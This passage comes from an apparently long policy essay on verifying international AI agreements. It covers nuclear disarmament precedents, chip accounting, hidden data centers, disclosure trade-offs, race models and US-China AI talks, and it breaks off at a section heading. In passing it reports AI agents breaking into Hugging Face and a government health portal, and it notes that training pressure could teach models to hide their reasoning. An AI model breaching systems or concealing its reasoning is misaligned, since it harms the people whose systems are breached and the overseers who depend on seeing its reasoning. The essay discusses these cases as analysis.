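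Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about these purchases, so they could compare Libya's account with their own information. They hadn't known that Libya also had drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon. Because the drawings were sensitive, only two inspectors with clearance from nuclear-armed states studied them. The inspectors used what they learned to look for equipment that could have been used to build the weapon. The United States removed sensitive material from Libya, including a storage cylinder of uranium gas.

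Other governments largely believed Libya. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations, and nobody attacked Libya over its weapons programs. But in March 2011, after Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising, NATO countries began bombing his forces under a Security Council authorisation to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. The new government then reported chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared, even though other countries had treated Libya's disclosure as a success.

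North Korea's government said in 2011 that the West had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it. There is no good evidence that the United States and Britain planned this in 2003. But Gaddafi's disclosure did nothing to protect him when other countries attacked for a different reason. Nuclear weapons might have deterred them, though Libya's failing program might never have produced any. A state that gave up a successful program would lose more protection than Libya did.

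### What a continuing program lacks

South Africa's government had less to fear from abroad by 1993 than when it built the bombs, and it was preparing to give up power at home. Both changes made it easier to believe that the program was over. Saddam and Gaddafi remained in power, so their rivals had to judge whether they might restart their weapons programs. A state that is still developing advanced AI usually has the same government and rivals as before, so it has no such change to cite.

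The inspectors in South Africa could also track the uranium, which is hard to make and impossible to copy. After engineers melted a bomb down, inspectors could check that its uranium had returned to the civilian stock. AI chips leave some comparable evidence, because factories make them in known numbers and they use electricity. Model weights leave no such evidence, and a developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors can't prove that it has no other copy. Proving that a state has no hidden data centers is a separate problem.

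South Africa's production records let inspectors reconstruct most of what its enrichment plant had done over 15 years. An AI program could keep even more detailed records of which chips it used, when and for whom. But a government could alter digital logs, so inspectors would trust them more if an outside body had received sealed copies when the logs were made. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that states can expand quickly if they later agree to stricter rules.

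The largest difference is that South Africa had no weapons program left to protect. Its old production figures were of little use to an attacker, while the records of a continuing AI program could still help one. South Africa could also keep inspectors away from its missiles and still let them check the bombs. It needed to prove only once that its bombs were gone, apart from routine checks that it wasn't building new ones. A government with a continuing AI program has to keep producing new evidence, because it can start a different training run on the same chips the day after inspectors leave.

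## Showing that no hidden AI program exists

A government that opens its data centers to inspectors has to show that its declaration is complete as well as correct. It must show that the declared facilities do only what it says they do, that it has no other large facility at home, and that it rents no undeclared computing power abroad.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at a declared data center have to check that the operator ran the computations it reported, that those computations obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors also have to check that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips, whether in a secret building, in a closed-off part of a known one, or spread over many small sites.

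A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports about declared sites but find only 40 percent of hidden sites, the state will hide a site. Raising the share of false reports caught to 99 percent would do little to reassure a rival.

Baker and colleagues would search for hidden programs by counting AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Tracking electricity would require inspectors to look into much of the economy, because nearly everything uses it, and algorithms are easy to hide because they fit on a storage device.

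### A balance of chips

Inspectors could draw up a balance for a country's AI chips, much as they did for South Africa's uranium:

chips that should be present = stock when tracking began + chips made or imported since − chips exported − chips destroyed

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Stock when tracking began (estimate) | 2,000,000 |
| Made or imported since | + 8,600,000 |
| Exported | − 200,000 |
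| Destroyed, with proof | − 400,000 |
| Should be present | 10,000,000 |
| Inspectors find | 9,850,000 |
| Missing | 150,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the inspectors' success rate of 98.5 percent comes from "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed accounts of how AI might develop. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), they do this partly by tracking 98.5 percent of AI chips, using audited data centers called whitesites.

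The missing 1.5 percent, or 150,000 chips, could be enough for a very large program. Baker and colleagues call AI development large-scale if it uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and the missing chips would fill 30 clusters of 5,000. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* that creating the largest models took tens of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues thought that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The missing chips could therefore have supported a program close to the frontier at that time, though leading clusters have grown since.

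A strict limit on training would require much more accurate accounting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, 150,000 chips would exceed the limit in less than five hours, and about 320 would exceed it in 90 days. An ordinary counting error could easily hide 320 chips, which are only 0.003 percent of the 10 million.

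How much a hidden program matters depends on what the rival fears. If it fears that the other state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, it will compare the hidden program with its own. A secret cluster of 150,000 chips would probably not overtake an open one with a million similar chips unless it used much better methods. If the rival fears that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, even a program far behind its own could be dangerous, and the rival will want to know whether the missing chips are enough to build one.

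### Why the same gap can mean different things

Inspectors need to add up computing power as well as count chips, because the missing chips may be old or new. Suppose the country has nine million old chips and one million new ones, and a new chip does ten times as much work as an old one. If all 150,000 missing chips are old, less than 1 percent of the country's computing power is missing. If they are all new, almost 8 percent is missing.

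Chips bought before tracking began may be the hardest to count. Most companies that sell the main AI chips don't publish exact sales numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates worldwide sales, using company revenue for Nvidia and AMD chips, but warns that its estimates are often very uncertain. If the opening stock of two million is wrong by 10 percent, as many as 350,000 chips could be missing, or inspectors could have found 50,000 more than should exist. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of these older chips and their owners, but expect this to be difficult.

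Foreign sales records are also becoming less useful for tracking China's AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, the Chinese government wants domestic suppliers such as Huawei to provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the chips. Nvidia's accounts would not cover those chips. A rival would need reliable production records from Chinese factories, or would have to estimate their output.

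Some missing chips may have broken. If 3 percent of the 10 million chips fail in a year and their owners discard half of those without recording it, that explains the entire gap. But a dishonest government could offer the same explanation, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check samples of chips at every stage from the factory to destruction.

A fixed percentage also becomes less reassuring as the number of chips grows. If the country had 30 million chips instead of 10 million, accounting for 98.5 percent of them would leave 450,000 missing instead of 150,000. To keep the number at 150,000, the government would have to account for 99.5 percent.

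Honest countries will have gaps too, so a gap doesn't prove that a country is cheating. If a rival treated every gap as evidence of a secret program, a bookkeeping error could lead to an attack. Governments can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how large a gap justifies further action and what that action will be. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation and then investigating particular places. If doubts remained, the rival could demand closer inspections or a temporary halt at some data centers.

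### Looking for buildings and people

A secret program also needs electricity and cooling. If each of the 150,000 chips uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, together they need 225 megawatts, as much as a small city. Infrared satellite images might show the heat if the chips were in one place. If they were spread over 50 sites, each site would need only 4.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial building.

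Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and suppliers' records as supporting evidence, because a determined state could evade any of them. But hiding a data center would probably require more contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it.

AI development already involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centers. If 200 people know about a secret program and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent.

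Whistleblower schemes and interviews are useful, but nobody can say how reliable they would be against a powerful state. Employees don't decide independently whether to reveal a hidden program, and a government can choose loyal people and watch them closely. AI may also take over much of the work, leaving fewer people who could reveal the program.

Intelligence agencies can search without the other government's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues expect spying to make it harder for a state to hide sites by leaving them off its declaration, but they don't expect it to reveal everything a rival's data centers compute. An honest declaration makes the spies' work easier, because they can compare it with what they already know and concentrate on any sites it doesn't explain.

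Several kinds of evidence together can be much more convincing than any one of them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a secret program. The chip balance would reveal such a program 60 percent of the time, satellites and power records 40 percent, and spies and staff 50 percent. If the methods fail independently, all three would miss the program only 12 percent of the time, and finding nothing would lower the rival's estimate to about 3 percent. But the same precautions might defeat all three. If a program that escaped the chip balance always escaped the other two, the rival's estimate would fall only to about 9 percent.

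### What the verification studies promise

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a state's compliance on its own. Security features in the chips could record what the chips run, devices could sample the data passing between them, and sensors could measure their power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programs, national intelligence and staff interviews.

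Most technical methods check what known chips are doing. To deal with hidden chips, manufacturers could build chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. A secret data center would then soon become useless. But a state that fears sabotage has good reason to reject chips that a rival could help switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the rival see requests for permission but not refuse them.

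The locks would also have to withstand attacks by a government. Individual researchers with little money have broken the security features of chips made by leading companies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips would be easier to replace, but they are better at revealing misuse in declared buildings than at finding undeclared ones.

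Scher and colleagues propose gathering known chips in monitored facilities and tracking new ones as they leave the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for the rest, using company records, power consumption, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. Moving chips to fewer places would make them easier to count, but an attacker would then need to hit fewer sites.

| Source | Stated confidence | Development time |
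|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | States could eventually verify compliance, but could probably get around the technical layers today | Whistleblower programs and interviews first; technical layers after substantial research |
| Harack and colleagues | States can't verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort | Perhaps several months for devices outside the chips; several years for new chips |
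| Scher and colleagues | The agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today | Gradual introduction in stages |
| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | The plan would track 98.5 percent of chips | One to two years for verification technology |

These estimates partly measure different things. Harack and colleagues want governments to be able to check detailed rules on computing, even at military and intelligence sites, without exposing secrets. They assume that developers can train a model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Scher and colleagues propose a broader halt, which is probably easier to check than detailed rules. They would also let the coalition disrupt forbidden projects.

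The estimates also depend on governments wanting verification to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the main decision-makers are committed to cooperation. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. None of this research shows that a government could prove today that it had no hidden program. Even the estimate of several months applies to devices to be installed in buildings that inspectors already knew about.

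### Progress that needs no new chips

Even a perfect chip count could mislead a rival about another state's progress. In his AI Frontiers article on the observability problem, Arnold argues that chips and data centers are incomplete measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, and its abilities surprised American officials and developers.

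Better algorithms would also make missing chips more dangerous. If they halved the computation needed for a given result each year, then after three years 150,000 missing chips could do what would have taken 1.2 million at the time the chips disappeared. If everyone had the same algorithms, the secret program would not gain on its competitors, but it might still reach a dangerous level of ability.

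Arnold also worries that a developer might make a breakthrough and use it within days, before a rival understood what had happened. Building a large hidden cluster takes longer, so occasional chip counts may be enough to find one. But an operator can quickly switch a declared cluster to different work, and only frequent or continuous checks could catch that in time.

Arnold's other two concerns are that many laboratories develop AI at scattered sites, and that spying on a rival's progress can turn into stealing its methods. Chip tracking partly addresses the first, because inspectors can follow chips wherever their owners put them. Cooperative checks may address the second by giving each side less reason to spy. Neither measure would reveal a new algorithm that existed only in a researcher's notes.

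The warning sign that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on is a fleet of AIs designing its successors. Such a fleet would need many chips, so monitoring could help reveal it. But the fleet might look from outside like a busy commercial service, so inspectors would also need to know what the AIs were doing.

Readers debated the same problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One thought researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, most new ideas will help those with many chips far more than those with few, and counting chips will remain useful. But the second reader gave no evidence for the figure, and the remaining 10 percent could include such an algorithm.

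Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues would ban some research outright. A research ban is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an idea without a large building. A third reader warned that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly.

Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to work forever. As chips and algorithms improve, secret projects will need fewer chips, and countries will eventually have to defend themselves against AI they can't prevent others from building. Verification would give them time to prepare. Plan A assumes they have about ten years before computing that nobody can track becomes feasible. A government that relies on proving it has no hidden program should therefore expect its evidence to become less convincing over time.

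### The claim that China cannot be checked

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected relying on Chinese promises to slow AI development. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He contrasted this with the Cold War, when the United States could check Soviet commitments.

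Sacks is largely right about the present. Harack and colleagues also conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, and Baker and colleagues think a state could probably defeat today's technical verification methods. China's growing production of its own chips makes it harder to rule out hidden data centers. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

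But some AI commitments could be checked, so Sacks goes too far if he means that none ever could. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within five years. Some narrower promises would be easier to check now. If China promised to leave a particular data center unfinished, satellites could show whether construction continued. The promise would not rule out a secret program elsewhere, but it could limit a project that worried the United States.

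The Cold War comparison also supports Sacks less than it seems to, because the superpowers took until 1987 to agree on how to inspect intermediate-range missiles. The current lack of a method for inspecting AI programs is weak evidence that nobody can develop one.

A government that believed Sacks might not pay for the research that could prove him wrong. Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was under way in early 2025 on most of the technical problems they listed. The main exceptions were $4.1 million in grants for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work announced in 2025. By comparison, China's planned data center network would cost about $295 billion.

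## Which facts about an AI program can be revealed

A government can't yet prove that it has no hidden AI program, but it can choose what to reveal about the program it acknowledges. Some facts would reassure a rival while revealing almost nothing useful, but others would let the rival copy the program.

A disclosed fact can help a competitor build better AI as well as help an attacker. The same rival may be both, but few facts are equally useful for building AI and for attacking it. A new training algorithm is very useful to a competitor and almost useless for bombing a data center, while the opposite is true of a plan of the data center's power supply.

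| Fact | Fear it answers | What a competitor gains | What an attacker gains | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | The program is big enough to win a decisive lead | A yardstick for its own spending | Little from a national total | Roughly, from outside estimates |
| Data center sites | There is a secret program elsewhere | Little | A ranking of targets, if the list shows what each site does | The largest sites |
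| Sizes of training runs | A sudden leap is coming | An idea of what the next model requires | The time to strike, if it hears in advance | Partly, from outside estimates |
| Budget and chain of command | The armed forces run the program, or nobody controls it | The other side's priorities | People to recruit, threaten or kill | Partly |
| Intended uses | The program is a bid for dominance | Commercial plans | Which sites matter to the armed forces | Commercial products only |
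| Results of capability tests | The lead is about to become decisive | Proof that something can be done | A deadline | Mostly for released models |
| Safety methods and incidents | The owner will lose control, or an accident is really an attack | Better control of its own models | Weak points in the safeguards | Many methods, some incidents |
| Algorithms | There has been a secret breakthrough | Much of the leader's advantage | Little | Older ones |
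| Model weights | The model has abilities that its owner hides | The model itself | A copy on which to practise attacks | Only if the developer releases them |
| Security arrangements | Criminals or a third state will steal the model | Little | A way in | In outline |

The last column describes commercial programs. Almost none of these facts would be public for a secret military one.

### Scale, timing and purpose

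Total compute is the safest fact to reveal, provided the government gives one figure for the whole country. A rival can compare the figure with its own total, and an attacker doesn't learn which building to hit. Disclosing a limit on the number of chips each project uses may reassure the rival more. Suppose a government has four million AI chips and its rival has five million. The government could still be using three million of its chips to build a single model. If it adds that no project uses more than 200,000, the rival knows that it could easily assemble a larger project. The rival can rely on either figure only to the extent that it can count the country's chips.

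A list of data centers lets the rival check the government's account against satellite pictures. The list becomes dangerous when it also shows what each site does. A government with 60 large data centers could list them all without identifying the two that train its most advanced models. This protects those two sites, but they are the ones the rival most wants to know about.

A developer can safely report the size of a training run once the run is over and the developer has stored copies of the model elsewhere, because knowing when the run took place no longer helps an attacker. But a rival that fears a sudden leap wants to know about large runs before they start. The government could promise that nobody in the country will start a run above a certain size before next July, without saying when smaller runs begin. This promise would cover only part of the risk, because developers also use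 a lot of compute for experiments and for running finished models, which can help with further research.

A budget shows who pays for the program, and a chain of command shows who can order its use. Disclosing the chain of command addresses the fear that a general or a company director could use a powerful model against another country without the government's approval. A government can name the office that must approve such an order without naming the people who work there. It can also list the program's intended uses, but the list will be more convincing if it also says which uses the government has ruled out, because a single breach would then show that the statement was false.

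### Capability results

Test results are the hardest entry to judge because disclosing them could either reassure or alarm a rival. Rivals fear what a program's models can do, and test results show this more directly than chips or budgets. In the earlier example, the rival put q at 0.39, partly because it gave the program a 70 percent chance of achieving a decisive advantage if one was possible. A disappointing result might lower that chance to 40 percent and q to 0.22, and the rival would not attack. An impressive result might raise the chance to 90 percent and q to 0.50.

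Weak results are also harder to believe than strong ones. A model that solves a difficult problem clearly has the ability, but a model that fails may have had poor instructions or too few tools, or its developer may not have tried hard. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If a careful test would expose 70 percent of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm, a clean result lowers the rival's estimate to 17 percent. If the developer runs the test itself, and the rival thinks the test would expose only 20 percent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 35 percent.

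A series of results can give a rival a deadline for an attack. If a developer's models complete 20, 35 and then 50 percent of a set of AI research tasks in successive quarters, the rival will expect them to reach 80 percent about six months later, and may decide to strike before then. Competitors also learn from a high score that the goal is within reach and worth paying for.

A government could instead report only whether its models have crossed certain thresholds, such as the ability to do AI research without human help. It should commit to reporting before it knows the results, so that the rival can't suspect it of publishing only the reassuring ones. But if a model crossed a threshold, the government would have to tell its rival at the most dangerous moment. If it stopped reporting, the rival would probably conclude that a model had crossed one.

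Threshold reports therefore suit a government that expects to stay below the threshold for years, or that has agreed with its rival on what will happen when its program reaches the threshold, such as a halt while they negotiate. If a government intends to continue past the threshold, its reports would show its rival how much time is left to act before then.

### What rivals do when they can see each other's progress

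Capability results also affect how carefully each side works. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone.

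The teams' choices also depend on enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds losing. When e is 0, a team values another team's safe victory as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of

s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.8, and e is 1. The team that is behind has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 0.8. The leader can then afford a safety level of only 0.2 if it wants to win, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.8, the chance would be 20 percent.

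Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and about their own. The safest case in their model is one in which no team knows even its own capability. But governments already have some idea of how good their own programs are. Disclosure would let a government that knows only its own position see its rival's as well, and the effect of that change depends on the numbers. Solving the two-team model for two sets of invented values gives these chances of disaster:

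| | Each team knows only its own capability | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 1 | 56% | 42% |

In the first case, capabilities vary so much that a strong team can assume it is well ahead and take its time. Disclosure may reveal a close rival and make the team hurry. In the second case, even the strongest possible team cuts corners if it doesn't know how far ahead it is, so it may slow down when it learns that its rival is far behind.

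In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far enough apart to relax, or so close that they neglect safety even more. In the model, this knowledge usually reduces the risk, except when the race is very decisive. But a government that fears another state's decisive strategic advantage probably believes it is in such a race.

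Both models are about accidents caused by haste, and neither lets the state that is behind attack the leader. If it can attack, a disclosure that lowers the risk of an accident tends to raise the risk of an attack, and vice versa. Showing that the leader is only slightly ahead gives its rival less reason to attack, but gives both sides more reason to hurry. Showing a wide gap lets the leader work more carefully, but the state behind may decide to attack while it still can.

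Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. If he is right, exchanging capability results would be more likely to speed up the race than to provoke an attack. That could change if one country's AI began to improve itself much faster.

### Safety methods and incidents

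Safety information seems easier to share. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states publish their alignment methods (techniques for making AI do what its developers intend) and keep their AI's capabilities private. States would publish training procedures, tests that anyone can run, and the results of deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. The essay claims that this would not weaken a state's strategic position, because alignment methods don't help a rival train bigger models, and that every country is safer if its rivals can control their AI.

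The essay then concedes that some methods can make a model both safer and more useful. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training. For such methods, the essay suggests either accepting a small loss or leaving out the details that improve capabilities, even if that makes the work harder to reproduce. It is therefore too strong to say that a state loses "nothing" by sharing safety methods, although it would probably lose little by sharing tools that only monitor a model.

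Better alignment reduces the fear of losing control but may increase the fear of domination, because a government can't rely on a weapon that may ignore its orders. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that another state will build a superintelligence and try to use it for conquest. If the AI would obey its owner only half the time, the rival faces a 20 percent chance of conquest and a 20 percent chance that nobody controls the AI. If a better method raises the chance of obedience to 90 percent, these become 36 and 4 percent. A rival that considers the two outcomes equally bad is no safer. If the other state shares the method, the rival can use it on its own models. That is a good reason to share it, but sharing it doesn't prove that the other state is harmless.

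Some safety facts can reassure outsiders without revealing a method. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked companies whether their models' designs let them reason in an internal code instead of English. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said they didn't use such designs, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR. A competitor learns very little from that answer. But a foreign government would want to check it, and other safety promises have proved hard to keep. Many companies have said they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because that pressure could teach the models to hide what they are doing. Several have since reported training on it by accident.

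A state can report an incident to address another state's fear that an accident was really an attack. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without step-by-step human direction. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar incident was not deliberate.

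A prompt admission would help, but a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. The admission would be more convincing if it told the victim how the agents got in and how to shut them out, because an attacker would not want to give up that access. These details would also reveal some of what the agents can do. They could help other attackers too, so the government should send them privately and publish them only after the victim has fixed the weakness.

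### Opening up the research itself

"AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes much more openness. Under its "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Governments could then discuss any work that worried them and agree to ban it. As Planned Obsolescence explains, the model weights and customers' data would stay secret, and not even the researchers could look at the weights directly.

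This would save outsiders from having to know in advance which facts matter. When METR prepared a report on the risk that companies could lose control of their AI, it had to show how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also remove information from the report, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss their answers. A rival that asks for a fixed list of facts must also choose them in advance, and it may not know about the development it should fear most.

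The obvious objection to disclosure is that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The blog accepts this objection and expects a more limited system, in which outside auditors examine companies. It adds that Plan A would regulate compute, another large part of the American lead.

A government that fears an attack, however, may protect itself by giving up some of its lead. If a rival gets the same algorithms and therefore lowers the chance of a decisive American advantage from 70 to 40 percent, q falls to 0.22 in the earlier example, as it does after a disappointing test. The rival has less reason to suspect a trick than it would with a test, because it can try the algorithms itself. But this is a large sacrifice, and a government that wants a decisive lead for its own security would refuse to make it.

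Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety and goals is probably beneficial, but warns that openness about code and science, and possibly capabilities, could narrow the gap between competitors just before someone builds advanced AI. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on precautions and still win, but not if its lead shrinks to a month. He also sees an advantage, since a small group would be less likely to monopolise the benefits.

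Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would agree to slow down to avoid the crowded race. If they published their research without limiting the race, they could make a preventive attack less likely but a serious accident more likely.

Another objection is that publication would inform others besides the rival. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that a highly efficient algorithm would spread this way. The reader proposed placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while making it a crime to share advanced AI knowledge with people who lack security clearances. The project replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims.

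That is a good reason for openness in general, but to prevent an attack, the leader only needs to inform the rival's government. The reader's proposal would do this with less risk that others would copy the research. The leader would still lose its technical advantage over the rival, and third countries that feared both powers would learn nothing.

Model weights should stay secret even if a government shares its algorithms. A rival that gets the weights avoids paying for the chips, data and training it would still need if it had only the algorithms, and it can search the model for flaws in private. Supervised testing can show a rival much of what the model can do without giving it a copy. Similarly, a government can state which security standard its developers meet without describing the guards, networks or alarms.

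### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to exchange very little of this information. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue.

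After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the November agenda, expected the governments to work on defining a major risk and deciding which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise it might not know what it was supposed to disclose.

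On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Sharing a testing method is much safer than sharing the results. China could learn how American evaluators look for dangerous hacking abilities without seeing the latest American model's score, so it would learn little about how close the United States was to a decisive advantage.

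Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a broader version, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

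This understanding concerns the chain of command, but neither government offered a way to check it. It also does more to address the fear that a machine will start a war than the fear that a human leader will use AI to dominate others. Trump separately announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two sides would negotiate them.

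The next session of the AI dialogue was separate from the Shenzhen summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said the two governments had confirmed the session for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither report shows that the session took place.

The planned exchanges therefore fall almost entirely in the row for safety methods and incidents. The two governments have not announced plans to share compute figures, training run sizes, capability test results or algorithms. An incident channel could stop a runaway AI agent from starting a crisis, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared a deliberate bid for dominance.

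Larger exchanges look unlikely for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

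Even the incident channel may be hard to maintain. Triolo thinks it could be useful in a period of tension but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports an escaped AI agent may have to reveal what the agent could do and which defences it got through. If the other side used that report to improve its own hacking tools, the government would probably disclose less in its next one.

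## Limited access and neutral inspectors

A state can admit inspectors but limit what they see, or it can let a neutral body study its secrets and tell the rival only the conclusion. Negotiators and engineers developed both methods for chemical and nuclear weapons inspections, and researchers are now trying to adapt them to AI.

### Inspecting a site without seeing all of it

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield secrets unrelated to the question being checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most detailed rules for it. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The host can't refuse, although three-quarters of the convention's executive council can block an abusive request within 12 hours.

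The two sides first negotiate the perimeter. The host may propose a different boundary from the accuser's, but it should enclose the accuser's whole area, so the host can't cut out a suspicious building. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary applies. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving. The host has to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

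Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. The inspectors are then more likely to find banned work that occupies several rooms than work confined to one, as in the example of the suspicious tremors.

A host that refuses inspectors access to a room has to make every reasonable effort to offer other proof, such as partly uncovering shrouded equipment or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. When Iraq kept inspectors out of a palace, its enemies couldn't tell whether it was hiding weapons or protecting Saddam Hussein. A refusal is easier to interpret when the host has to offer substitutes, because a host that rejects those too has fewer innocent explanations.

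No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify it, may invite a counter-demand, or may look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to a country's nuclear activities, makes such visits more routine. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, but the agency must still be able to get credible assurance that nothing is hidden. Baker notes that investigating a suspicious site is politically much easier under these protocols. An AI agreement would probably work better if it also scheduled regular visits, so that a request for access didn't start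 a crisis.

The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would be far too slow for AI. Chemicals leave traces that may survive for 108 hours, but an operator can delete files and switch its chips to other work in minutes. Inspectors would need records that the host could no longer change by the time they arrived.

### Measuring a secret object

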